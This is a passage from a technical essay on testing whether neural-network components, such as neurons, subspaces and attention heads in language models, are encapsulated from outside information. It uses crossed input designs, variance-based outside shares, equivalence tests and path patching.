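| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

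The difference in accuracy loss for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The other losses are large partly because the method feeds the neurons values that point to the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used the neurons' average activations instead in one of the models, the loss within language was 6.2 points rather than 19.6, still about ten times the loss in other domains.

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, so the overlap might reflect only the wording. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It did well on the language tasks but failed at reasoning, mostly because it preferred the same answer for both members of a pair. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with an average of 4.4 times in the large models. Without the language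 tasks, GPT-2's ratio was only 1.6. The prompts alone therefore do not produce the division into four domains. Prompt similarity also recovered the domains much less well than neuron overlap did, with agreement scores of at most 0.39. GPT-2 is both small and poor at reasoning, so the control leaves open whether the division comes with reasoning ability or with size.

The specialisation is strongest among the top-ranked neurons. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. That ratio of only 1.4 is close to the ratio between Hanna and colleagues' medians of 0.15 and 0.11. Hanna and colleagues may have found less separation partly because their circuits had to include enough connections to preserve most of the performance, although connections and neurons are not directly comparable. Ablating the top 5% in one model lowered performance by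 16.6 points in other domains, compared with 43.0 points in the same domain.

### From specialised neurons to encapsulated ones

Han and colleagues provide strong evidence about what these neurons are needed for, but hardly any about what information they can use. The first factor in the score, $z - z'$, measures how a neuron responds to its input, but it does so using a minimal pair, which changes the fact the task is about and keeps almost everything else the same. A test of encapsulation would need to hold that fact fixed and vary everything else. A neuron can therefore rank highly for subject-verb agreement because it responds to the subject's number, regardless of what else it responds to.

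The ablation results have a similar limitation. When replacing the activations of language neurons leaves an answer about physics unchanged, the neurons may have had the same activations for both physical situations, or their activations may have differed without later components using the difference. Only the first would be evidence of encapsulation, and an unchanged answer is consistent with either.

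Finding out which is true matters because the neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers. They read from the same residual stream, so neurons that serve one domain may well have access to information from another. Han and colleagues expect the domains to work together. Their example is the end of a detective novel, where predicting the next word may require deduction, an understanding of people's motives and a sense of whether a bullet could have come through the window.

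Their neurons would be good candidates for a test of encapsulation. An experimenter could record the activations of the neurons for subject-verb agreement while the model reads phrases such as "The keys that he dropped in the lake" and "The corks that he dropped in the lake". Both subjects are plural, but keys sink and corks float. The phrases would need to include many different objects so that the physical outcome was not tied to particular words. The experimenter would also need to show that the stream already contained information about the outcome when the neurons ran. If it did, and the neurons responded to number but not to sinking or floating, this would be evidence that they are encapsulated from that piece of physical reasoning.

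A first check could use the existing sentences. One of the physical tasks asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and its alternative version asks which is *harder*. This change reverses the physical answer but keeps the grammar the same. Comparing the language neurons' activations on these pairs would show whether they respond to the reversal, though a response might also come from the changed word.

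### Specialised subspaces

Looking at individual neurons can miss specialisation that exists in subspaces. Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity. They multiply a layer's activations $h$ by a table of numbers $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for whatever remains:

$$Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_{\text{rest}}).$$

At the unit level, $Q$ may only reorder the neurons, so each function must have its own neurons. At the orthogonal level, $Q$ may also rotate the axes. At the linear level, it may also stretch and skew them within limits, as long as no information is lost.

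They score a double dissociation by removing one block at a time. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the losses of accuracy on the tasks that the removed blocks are supposed to serve, and let $k_1$ and $k_2$ be the losses on the tasks that should be spared. The index is

$$\max\big(\min(s_1, s_2) - \max(k_1, k_2),\ 0\big).$$

In one experiment, small recurrent networks received noisy information about motion and colour, and a signal indicating which to report. The intact networks were right 87% of the time on each. Without the motion block, their accuracy fell to 51% on motion and 84% on colour. Without the colour block, it fell to 85% on motion and 56% on colour. The smaller intended loss is about 0.31 and the larger unintended loss is about 0.04, so the index is about 0.28.

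Another set of recurrent networks learned 11 tasks at once. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. When the neurons used the tanh activation function, which levels off at both ends, the index for this pair of tasks was 0.00 at the unit level, 0.37 at the orthogonal level and 0.47 at the linear level, so the tasks were separable, but not by neuron. In networks that used the softplus activation function instead, the index was already 0.59 at the unit level.

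The dissociations seem to reflect how the networks work, and not just a $Q$ flexible enough to separate anything. For two other pairs of tasks, which share much of their computation, the index never exceeded about 0.05, even at the linear level. In the motion and colour networks, random transformations that stretched the space as much as the trained ones scored almost zero.

The motion and colour networks also illustrate that a direction can carry information without being needed for accurate performance. Saha and colleagues found that the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion explained 77% of the variance, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

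### A test closer to encapsulation

Saha and colleagues tested subspaces in image and language models by retrieval rather than by removing them. For the image models, they rendered 100 scenes in each of 100 artistic styles, making 10,000 test pictures. For each picture, they found the nearest neighbours in the content subspace and in the style subspace, and checked whether those neighbours shared its scene or its style.

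In Swin-Base, an image model, the linear transformation gave a content subspace that was much less sensitive to style than the style subspace was to content. The nearest neighbour in the content subspace had the same style only 14% as often as the nearest neighbour in the style subspace, but the nearest neighbour in the style subspace showed the same scene 69% as often as the one in the content subspace. When $Q$ could only reorder the neurons, the subspaces hardly differed.

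They ran a similar test on language models, using paraphrases that keep a sentence's meaning and other sentences that keep its grammatical structure but change the words. In GPT-2 XL, the meaning subspace retrieved a sentence with the same structure only about 5% as often as the syntax subspace did. The syntax subspace retrieved the paraphrase 21% as often as the meaning subspace did. The 21% figure is more relevant to a parser like Fodor's, which should be insensitive to meaning. It may overstate how much information about meaning the syntax subspace contains, since a paraphrase can also preserve some of the original structure.

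Retrieval comes closer to testing encapsulation than ablation does. It compares the part's own activations, rather than the network's final answer, across inputs that share the information the part is dedicated to but differ in other ways, such as one scene in many styles. The style subspace also shows that the same layer contains information about style, so the content subspace's relative insensitivity to style cannot be explained by the network failing to compute that information.

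However, retrieval measures only which inputs are closest to each other. If $d$ is content and $o$ is style in the earlier component $c = 3d + o$, then $c$ differs by at most 2 between two pictures with the same content and by at least 4 between two with different content. Retrieval by content would therefore be perfect, even though the outside share is 10%. To measure encapsulation, an experimenter would have to compare how much style changes the component's value with how much content does.

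Whatever invertible $Q$ we choose, some changes in the layer's activations will affect one block and leave the other unchanged. The finding that changes of style mostly resemble such changes shows how the layer stores information, but not whether any later component reads the content block by itself. Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace to see whether the model loses the ability to recognise objects but can still judge textures. Unlike retrieval, that would show whether the model needs the subspace to recognise objects.

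### Whether specialisation is enough

One could reply that a part only has to be specialised to count as a module. Csordás and colleagues define modules as the weights responsible for a function, much as Barrett and Kurzban define mental modules by their function. Specialisation is also useful, since an engineer might be able to remove one ability without harming others. Further training on one task is also less likely to disrupt another if the two depend on different weights. Han and colleagues suggest that this protection may be one reason specialisation develops.

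But a specialised part may still behave differently in new surroundings, as Fodor's point about isolation implies. Suppose a group of neurons does a model's arithmetic, but the tone of the surrounding text also affects their output. An experimenter who tested them on bare sums might find that they never made a mistake and that the model needed them only for arithmetic. They could still give wrong answers when a sum appeared in an angry letter. The test would reliably predict how they handled sums in the letter only if they were encapsulated from tone.

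A part with only one job may still respond to outside information, because that information can help with the job. This counters the argument that specialisation tends to produce encapsulation by leaving a part no reason to respond to anything else. When Jarvis and colleagues gave the attribute outputs in their linear networks a separate hidden layer, that layer became specialised, but the outputs were no less dependent on the labels.

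## Testing encapsulation by changing the input

To test directly whether a component is encapsulated from a fact, an experimenter changes the fact in the text, keeps the component's dedicated inputs fixed, and records what the component does. One pair of sentences is not enough, because the component might respond to the fact only when the subject is plural, or respond in opposite directions for singular and plural subjects. The experimenter therefore has to test every combination of values for the dedicated inputs and the outside information.

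### The crossed design

Suppose that a neuron in a language model seems to signal whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. An experimenter wants to know whether it is encapsulated from plausibility, that is, from whether the sentence describes something that could well happen. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the component and its job. Here the component is the neuron at the last word before the verb, and its job is to signal the subject's number.
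2. Declare the dedicated inputs $D$ and the outside information $O$. Here $D$ is the grammatical number of the subject and $O$ is plausibility.
3. Write inputs that combine every value of $D$ with every value of $O$ equally often.
4. Run the network on each input and record the neuron's output.
5. Compute the outside share, the fraction of the output's variance that remains when $D$ is fixed.
6. Repeat the experiment with new wordings.

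The third step takes the most care. One set of phrases could look like this:

| | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The nest in the tree; The nest in the trees | The nests in the tree; The nests in the trees |
| Implausible | The tree in the nest; The tree in the nests | The trees in the nest; The trees in the nests |

Swapping the nouns makes a phrase implausible without adding unusual words. The second noun is singular in half of the phrases in each cell and plural in the other half, so a neuron that responds to the second noun's number cannot seem to respond to the subject's. The plausible phrases in this set all end in "tree" or "trees", which confounds plausibility with the final word. A second set with "tree" and "garden" removes this confound by including implausible phrases with the same ending, such as "The garden in the tree".

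*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) crossed three variables in its prompts and split the activations at the last token in a way that suits this design. The method, functional ANOVA, divides each activation into an overall mean, a term for each variable alone, and interaction terms for what the variables do only in combination. Let $A$ be the subject's number, $B$ plausibility and $C$ the second noun's number. The variance of the neuron's output is then

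$$V_A + V_B + V_C + V_{AB} + V_{AC} + V_{BC} + V_{ABC}.$$

Only $V_A$ belongs to the neuron's job. The sum of the other six terms, divided by the total, is the outside share for plausibility and the second noun's number together. Dividing the sum of the four terms with $B$ in their subscripts by the same total gives the outside share for plausibility alone.

If the component's output is a vector, a few entries may vary so much that they dominate the sum. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, had this problem with whole activation vectors and divided each entry by its standard deviation before splitting up the variance. The study also gives a reason for the sixth step, since it found that how a model represents a word's part of speech or grammatical role depends partly on which word it is. If the same is true of grammatical number, a neuron may signal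 "plural" more strongly for "trees" than for "nests", and a result from two nouns may not hold for others.

### A leak that averages to zero

Suppose that the neuron's average outputs are as follows, where a positive output favours "is" and a negative one favours "are":

| | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Implausible | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The average is 0 for plausible phrases and also 0 for implausible ones. An experimenter who compared only these two averages would conclude that plausibility has no effect. But for singular subjects the output varies between 2.0 and 1.0, with a variance of 0.25, and for plural subjects it varies just as much. The four outputs together have a variance of 2.5, so the outside share is

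$$\frac{0.25}{2.5} = 10\%.$$

If $d$ is $+1$ for a singular subject and $-1$ for a plural one, and $o$ is $+1$ for a plausible phrase and $-1$ for an implausible one, the output is

$$c = 1.5\,d + 0.5\,d\,o.$$

Plausibility appears only multiplied by $d$, so its effects in the two columns cancel when averaged, as they did for the component that used outside information as a switch. For this reason, *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) calls a factor non-influential only if its total index is close to zero.

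Implausibility halves the neuron's signal, even though the share is only 10%. Suppose a plural second noun makes some other component push the choice of verb towards "are" by 1.5. In a plausible phrase the total is $2.0 - 1.5 = 0.5$, and the network correctly writes "is". In an implausible phrase the total is $1.0 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and the network incorrectly writes "are". The four averages are therefore worth reporting along with the share.

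### What makes a pass informative

A neuron that never activates meets the definition of encapsulation, because it gives the same output for every phrase. So the experimenter also has to show that the output responds to $D$. If the output hardly responds to anything, the outside share is unreliable, because it is a ratio of two numbers close to zero.

The experimenter also has to show that the network already contains the information that trees do not fit in nests when the neuron runs, just as a viewer of the Müller-Lyer lines has to know that they are equal. To check this, the experimenter can train a simple classifier to distinguish plausible phrases from implausible ones using the residual stream just before the neuron. The classifier should be tested on nouns it was not trained on, so that it cannot succeed by memorising which nouns go together. This is a better check than asking the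 network, because the neuron runs at the last word of the phrase, and the network might compute the answer only when it processes the question afterwards.

A classifier can succeed using information that the network never uses. For example, Saha and colleagues removed the direction for motion strength with almost no effect. The experimenter should therefore also find another part of the network that responds to plausibility in these phrases, and show that the model uses it to distinguish descriptions that make sense from those that don't. The neuron's insensitivity to plausibility then cannot be due to the network lacking information about it.

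The most demanding check is to include cases in which the outside information would help. In "The nests in the tree", the ending of "nests" already gives the subject's number, so plausibility adds nothing, and a neuron could ignore it there but use it elsewhere. The form of a noun such as "sheep" doesn't show its number, just as the sound alone could not identify the word in the speech experiment with "eel". "The sheep that formed a circle" has to be about several sheep, and "The sheep that weighed 90 kilos" is probably about one, but we can only work this out from knowledge of circles and sheep. The experimenter can add a third value of $D$, "unmarked", for such nouns. A neuron that is encapsulated from this knowledge will give the same output for both phrases.

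If the outputs differ, the neuron may still not be the part that used the knowledge. An earlier component might have computed the number of sheep and written it to the stream, where the neuron read it as an ordinary number signal. Changing the input cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the experimenter would have to trace the route by patching activations.

$O$ also needs to vary in more than one way. A tree in a nest is implausible because of its size, whereas an email from a pharaoh is implausible because of its date. A network may well handle these with different components, so a neuron that passes the test on examples about size might not pass it on examples about dates.

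### When the inputs mislead

A crossed design removes the correlation between $D$ and $O$ found in ordinary text, but the experimenter can accidentally reintroduce it. For example, a network may choose the wrong verb more often in implausible phrases. If the experimenter discards the phrases it gets wrong, more implausible phrases will be missing, perhaps mostly those with plural subjects. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) had similar gaps in its table of languages and emotions because a model made too few correct predictions for some combinations. With phrases this short, it is easier to discard all eight members of a set if one must be discarded.

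An edit meant to change only $O$ may also change $D$. For example, swapping the nouns in "The nests in the tree" along with their endings gives "The tree in the nests", which is implausible but also has a singular subject. The neuron's output will change, as it should, because the subject's number has changed, and the experimenter will mistake this for a leak. The table above avoids this by swapping the nouns but leaving the number endings in place. Some nouns, such as "data" and "team", are a problem even without a swap, because writers disagree about whether they take "is" or "are". It helps to have a few people choose the verb before running the network.

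Separating plausibility from everything that usually goes with it produces odd phrases. If trees in nests were rare in the training data, the network may process the whole phrase differently, and the neuron's signal might weaken for that reason alone. One remedy is to put the phrases in a context where they make sense, such as a cartoon about a giant bird. If the signal recovers there, the neuron was probably responding to surprise rather than to the fact that real trees are bigger than nests. It would still not be encapsulated from surprise, which is also outside information.

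### Objections from the psychology of vision

Psychologists face similar problems when they test encapsulation in people. Many experiments seem to show that beliefs, desires and moods change what a person sees, which would mean that vision is not encapsulated. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 175 papers since 1995 reporting such effects and argued that none provides compelling evidence for them. They described six recurring flaws and, for each, follow-up experiments showing that it explained a well-known result. Three of the flaws are mistaking effects on judgement, memory or attention for effects on perception, and each has a counterpart in neural networks.

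**Judgement.** In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than those who had thrown a light ball did. Woods and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with two sets of instructions. The ball's weight made no difference when they asked how far away the target visually appeared. It mattered only when they asked how far away people felt the target was, taking non-visual factors into account. The effort had apparently changed people's judgement of the distance and not what they saw. Similarly, a change in a network's final choice between "is" and "are" may not come from the number neuron, because later components that affect the choice may use plausibility. The experimenter can check this by recording the neuron itself, an advantage over the psychologist.

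Memory can produce what looks like an effect on vision. When words flash up for about a twentieth of a second, people recognise moral words such as "illegal" more accurately than words such as "limited". The moral words in the experiment were related to each other, so each could have made the next easier to retrieve from memory. Firestone and Scholl found the same advantage for words about clothing and for words about transport. A language model that processes each phrase in a separate run has no memory of the previous phrase, but if the experimenter puts several phrases into one prompt, attention heads can carry information from earlier phrases to later ones. Following the clothing experiment, the experimenter can also sort the phrases by an arbitrary property, such as whether they mention an animal. If the neuron responds to that property as much as to plausibility, its response isn't specific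 to plausibility.

**Attention.** People can deliberately switch between two ways of seeing a Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube. Later studies showed that the switch depends on which corner the person attends to, so it doesn't show that intention directly changes visual processing. Firestone and Scholl compare this to closing one's eyes, which changes the input to vision but not its processing, though they accept that attention can also affect perception in richer ways. In a network, an implausible phrase might change an earlier head's attention weights, so that a weaker number signal reaches the neuron. The experimenter can fix those weights at their values for the matching plausible phrase and run the implausible one again. If the neuron's output returns to its level for the plausible phrase, plausibility affected the signal before it reached the neuron. The neuron could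 then be encapsulated even though a circuit containing both it and the head is not.

Another of the six flaws is that two pictures may differ in more than their meaning. In a well-known study, a Black face looked darker than a White face of the same average brightness, supposedly because of what viewers believed about race. Firestone and Scholl blurred the faces, which kept the pattern of light and shade but made most viewers think the two people were of the same race. Those viewers still judged the first face to be darker. Invented nouns can remove the meaning from our phrases in a similar way. Nobody knows whether "The dax in the wug" is more plausible than "The wug in the dax". If this swap changes the neuron's output as much as swapping nests and trees does, the cause is not plausibility.

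The control with invented nouns also meets Firestone and Scholl's demand that researchers test cases in which the supposed effect should disappear. Their example is a report that thinking about unethical actions makes a room look darker. The original participants rated the room's brightness with a number. Firestone and Scholl had people choose a matching grey patch instead. If everything looked darker, the patches would too, and the effect should cancel out. People who had thought about unethical actions still chose a darker patch, so the effect was not a change in how the room looked.

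The journal published the article with commentaries, several of which defended the claim that thought affects perception. But even if Firestone and Scholl are right about every study, they have shown only that the evidence for such effects on vision is poor. Thought may still affect vision in ways nobody has yet demonstrated well, so a claim that vision is encapsulated needs its own evidence.

### How small a leak the data can rule out

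Suppose an experimenter tests the neuron on 20 sets of phrases and finds no statistically significant effect of plausibility. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes inferring "no effect" from such a finding as one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. A result can fail to reach significance because the effect is negligible or because there were too few measurements to detect it.

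An equivalence test can tell these apart. The researcher decides beforehand how large an effect would have to be to matter in either direction, which sets an upper and a lower bound, and then tests whether the data rule out effects beyond them. The usual procedure, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists, uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects above the upper bound and one to rule out effects below the lower bound. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies inside the bounds.

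In our example, we might want to show that the outside share for plausibility is below 1%. If plausibility changes the average output by $\delta_s$ for singular subjects and by $\delta_p$ for plural ones, the variance it causes with $D$ fixed is

$$\frac{\delta_s^2 + \delta_p^2}{8}.$$

Changing the subject's number moves the neuron's average output by 3, from 1.5 to −1.5, which contributes a variance of 2.25. Bounds of −0.3 and 0.3 on $\delta_s$ and $\delta_p$ keep the share below 1%.

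Suppose that the effect of plausibility varies across sets of phrases with a standard deviation of 1. With 20 sets, the 90% confidence interval extends about 0.39 on either side of the observed effect. That is too wide to fit within the bounds of ±0.3, so an experiment this small cannot support encapsulation, whatever the observed effect. With 200 sets, the interval extends about 0.12 on either side. An observed effect of 0.05 then gives an interval from −0.07 to 0.17, and the experimenter can conclude that any leak is smaller than 0.3.

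The experimenter has to do this separately for singular and plural subjects. In the leaky neuron of the earlier table, $\delta_s$ is 1 and $\delta_p$ is −1. These average to zero, so a test on the average could easily pass a neuron that loses half its signal.

Campbell and Lakens (2019), in *Can we disregard the whole model?*, avoid such cancellation by testing a share of variance directly. They test whether the data rule out a group of variables explaining a chosen fraction of the variance or more. With five variables, a bound of 10% and more than 184 observations, the data will always reveal some effect, rule out one as large as the bound, or do both. Applying the test to the outside share would require adapting it, because the share's denominator also includes the effect of $D$. The test also assumes independent observations. Eight phrases made from the same two nouns are not independent,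 so it is safer to count noun pairs than phrases.

Too few examples can also make a neuron seem to leak when it doesn't. Suppose plausibility has no effect on the neuron, but its output varies from phrase to phrase with a standard deviation of 1 for other reasons. With five phrases in each cell of the table, chance differences between the four averages will make the measured outside share about 4%. With 100 phrases in each cell, it will be about 0.2%. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons* corrects for this by estimating how much of the variance is sampling noise and subtracting it. The correction matters most for interactions, because averaging over many languages removes much of the noise from a neuron's general response to an emotion but not from its response to one emotion in one language.

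There is no universal rule for choosing the bounds. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves the force of a muscle. If acidity would have to change by about 0.3 pH units to explain the loss, a researcher could set bounds of 0.1 and reject acidity as the explanation if the measured change falls within them. For the number neuron, the experimenter could measure how far its output must fall before the network starts to choose the wrong verb, and set the bound well below that.

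According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, no statistical procedure can confirm that an effect is exactly zero unless we measure the entire population. We can sometimes do this with a network. From 200 nouns we can make 159,200 phrases of the form "The [noun] in the [noun]", counting singular and plural versions. A computer can run all of them, so we can calculate exactly the outside share for that list and the largest change that any swap produces. We still need statistics to draw conclusions about other nouns.

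With so many runs, the experimenter will probably detect some leak, however small. Tomek and colleagues point out that an effect can be statistically significant and still small enough to ignore. For most components in a transformer, a negligible leak is likely to be the best result available, since normalisation and attention mix a little of all the input into what each component receives.

### Sensitivity to context in language models

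Researchers have used parts of this procedure on neural networks, mostly for other purposes. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) used total Sobol' indices to explain networks' final decisions. Researchers have since looked inside language models for components that respond to the surrounding text.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found context-sensitive neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Some attention heads in that layer spread their attention widely and mostly regardless of what the individual words are. Together they roughly summarise the surrounding text, and some neurons in the same layer respond to recognisable properties of that text. Even an early component may therefore have access to simple facts about the context, so an experimenter testing one should include such facts in $O$.

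Irrelevant context can also change a model's answer. In one example from *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), a model preferred the word "crew" until a distracting passage shifted its preference towards "council". Setting the outputs of 80 attention heads to zero reversed the shift, which shows that the heads matter for the effect. But because this test measures only the answer, it leaves open the question from the ball-throwing experiment of whether the heads responded to the distraction themselves or a later component combined their ordinary output with it.

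Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, come closer to measuring what components respond to. They gave five models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the same statements about which points in a network of arrows were connected, and changed only the task. Changing the task altered how strongly interventions affected attention heads and later activations. In two of the models, they then kept the written instruction the same and edited an early activation. This switched which fact the model read, and the same heads responded to different facts.

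A head may therefore have no single set of dedicated inputs. It may respond to a fact only under instructions that make the fact relevant. The number neuron might likewise respond to plausibility when the prompt asks whether the sentence makes sense, but not when the model is continuing a text. The experimenter can cross the instruction with the other variables or claim encapsulation only for the instruction they used.

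## Testing encapsulation by patching activations

Recording a neuron's activation while varying the text can show that plausibility affects the neuron, but not how. The neuron may respond directly to plausibility information in the residual stream, or it may receive a weaker number signal from an earlier head when a phrase is implausible. Activation patching can distinguish these explanations by changing one internal signal while holding the others at their original values.

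### Upstream and downstream effects

In most patching experiments, the experimenter replaces a component's output and measures the network's final answer. This shows what depends on the component, but encapsulation is a limit on which information can affect the component itself. The usual experiment can therefore give the same result whether or not the component is encapsulated.

Suppose that one neuron computes $c_1 = 4d$ and another computes $c_2 = 4d + 2o$. The variable $d$ is $+1$ for a plural subject and $-1$ for a singular one, and $o$ is $+1$ for a plausible phrase and $-1$ for an implausible one. An experimenter patches each neuron's output from a run on "The nest in the tree" into a run on "The nests in the tree". Both phrases are plausible, so $o$ stays the same and both outputs fall by 8. The effect on the verb will also be the same if later components respond to the two neurons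 in the same way. Yet the first neuron has an outside share of 0 and the second has one of 20%. Ablation doesn't distinguish them either, because the network loses a signal for the subject's number in both cases.

A pair of phrases that differs only in $o$ is more useful, but an unchanged verb is still ambiguous. If the experimenter patches the second neuron's output from an implausible plural phrase into a plausible one, the output falls from 6 to 2. If this changes the verb, the neuron's output must have carried plausibility. If the verb stays the same, the output may still carry plausibility, because later components may depend only on whether it is positive. The same ambiguity affects the ablations by Han and colleagues.

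### Patching into a component

To find out what a component can use, the experimenter has to change what goes into it and record what comes out:

1. Choose two texts with the same dedicated inputs $D$ and different outside information $O$.
2. Run the network on both and store the activations.
3. Run the first text again. Among the signals that the component reads, replace only those that carry $O$ with their values from the second text.
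4. Record the component's output before any later part has processed it.
5. As a positive control, do the same with two texts that differ in $D$ and share $O$.

In an invented example, a component contributes 4.0 towards "are" in a plausible phrase with a plural subject. Patching in the signals that carry $D$ from a singular phrase moves the contribution to $-3.8$, a change of 7.8. Patching in the signals that carry $O$ from an implausible phrase moves it to 3.9, a change of 0.1. The outside effect is about 1.3% of the dedicated one. The outside share compares variances instead, so it is about 0.016% if the two effects simply add up and all four combinations are equally common.

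One more run, with both patches in place, can test whether the two effects add. If they do, the contribution should be $-3.9$. If it is $-3.0$ instead, $O$ changes the contribution by 0.1 when the subject is plural but by 0.8 when it is singular, and the outside share is about 0.6%.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues showed in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that a similar interaction affects ordinary patching scores. An experimenter can put a component's activation from a corrupted text into a run on the clean text, or do the reverse. The two methods give different scores whenever the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. For subject-verb agreement, where the two texts differed by one word, both methods ranked GPT-2 Small's attention heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). On another task in GPT-2 Medium, with less similar texts, the correlation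 was 0.15. A test of encapsulation should therefore also patch in both directions.

The experimenter also needs a baseline for judging a small effect. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook treatment of the method, recommends adding control patches of unrelated states. In our example, the experimenter could patch the same signals from a phrase with the same $D$ and $O$ but different nouns. If this also moves the contribution by 0.1, the experimenter has no reason to attribute the original 0.1 to plausibility. The patch must also carry $O$, because a patch that carries nothing will leave every component unchanged. The experimenter can check this by sending the same signals into a component already known to use plausibility.

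### Following one route at a time

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching, a method for changing only one component's input, in a study of GPT-2 Small. The experimenter chooses a sender, which is an attention head, and one or more receivers, such as the query, key or value input of a later head. The experimenter then runs the network on the original text, replacing the sender's output with its output on a second text and holding all other heads at their original values. The experimenter saves the values the receivers get in this run, then runs the original text again with those values in place and measures the answer.

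A test of encapsulation does not need the last run, because the saved values already show whether the sender changes the receiver's input, and we can calculate the receiving head's output from them. The MLP blocks between sender and receiver recompute their outputs, so the sender's signal may reach the receiver through them. To test only the direct connection, the experimenter has to hold these blocks fixed as well.

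Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add to a stream:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route to the output. If we treat each appearance as a separate copy, we get

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

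We can test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$ by giving $x_3$ a different text and leaving the other copies unchanged. $f_0$'s own contribution to the result, through $x_1$, stays the same.

Researchers have used activation patching to find out what induction heads depend on. In "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head helps the model predict "athan". On the simplest account, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it. The induction head then attends to a token marked as following "N" and copies it. Its value input should therefore depend only on the token to be copied, its query only on the current token, and its key only on the output of the earlier head.

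Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested each claim in a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. They ran a different, randomly chosen text through every route that should not matter if the claim is true, and measured how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changed. On their scale, 100% means the loss did not change, and 0% means it changed as much as it does when every route through the two induction heads gets a random text.

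| Input of the induction heads | Simplest account | Revised account |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |

Much of the apparent leakage behind the low scores for the value and query inputs came from the dedicated input itself. Several heads in the first layer attend partly to their own position, so they pass on a second copy of the same token. The revised account allows for this copy, which raises the scores by more than 20 points. An experimenter who declares one route as dedicated, rather than the information it carries, will mistake such copies for outside information.

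The key input depended on more than the simplest account allows. The revised account, which let the key input use only the token in question and the one before it, scored hardly any higher. Letting the keys and queries draw on three tokens raised their joint score from 52.5% to 59.5%. One of the heads also seems to copy words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding words match. With this copying included, the account of all three inputs together scored 73.5%, up from 28.2% initially. These scores are based on the model's loss, so they are not outside shares, although the heads are in the last layer and little processing follows them.

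### Finding where a leak enters

In the sheep example, path patching can also show whether it was the number neuron or an earlier head that used knowledge about circles and weights.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the neuron contributes 3.0 towards "are" after "The sheep that formed a circle" and $-1.0$ after "The sheep that weighed 90 kilos", a difference of 4.0. The experimenter reruns the first phrase, patching in only the earlier head's output from the second phrase, and the contribution falls to $-0.8$. Patching in everything else the neuron reads, while keeping the head's original output, lowers the contribution only to 2.8. The head accounts for 3.8 of the difference and the other signals for 0.2. The neuron itself hardly reads the knowledge, so the next step is to patch the head's inputs.

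Clarke describes this kind of arrangement, in which outside knowledge changes what one module passes to the next but the second module stays encapsulated. Patching can show that the change happens before the signal reaches the neuron, but not that the head and the neuron are two modules rather than two steps in one. If they belong to a single circuit, the same results show that the circuit uses outside knowledge. Patching does not reveal what each part is supposed to analyse, so the experimenter needs some other reason to draw a boundary between the head and the neuron.

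### Choosing the replacement

The result of a patch depends on the value the experimenter inserts. Zero ablation inserts zeros, which the network may never produce. Resampling ablation inserts the activation from another real text, chosen at random from some set. The choice of set determines which information the patch removes and which it keeps.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrated this with prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 usually continues with another number. GPT-2 continued the original prompts with a number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when they added noise to the input of one attention head, and to 83.9% for a second head. When they instead gave the heads input from prompts with a different number, the figures were 88.0% and 88.3%. The heads may therefore help the model detect that there is a number, regardless of its value. This doesn't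 show that they are encapsulated from the value, because patching the first head still shifted the model's predictions slightly, so its output must differ somewhat between numbers.

For encapsulation, the natural set is all texts with the same $D$. If $c$ and $c'$ are the component's outputs for two texts that share $D$ but have independently chosen $O$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c - c')^2 \mid D\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(c \mid D).$$

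The numerator of the outside share is half the squared difference, averaged over the values of $D$. Resampling $D$ and $O$ together gives the denominator in the same way. If the experimenter resamples only the signals on one route, the numerator measures what reaches the component by that route.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this idea to a whole hypothesis about a network. The hypothesis states which feature of the text each part represents. The experimenter replaces each part's activation with its value on another text that shares that feature, then checks whether the network still performs as well. Path patching is a simpler special case that makes no claim about which texts are equivalent for a part. If a neuron represents only the subject's number, for example, the plausibility of the replacement phrase should not matter. But causal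 scrubbing usually checks the network's final performance, so the hypothesis can pass even if the neuron's output changes with plausibility, as long as nothing later in the network depends on the change. To detect such a change, the experimenter also has to record the neuron's output.

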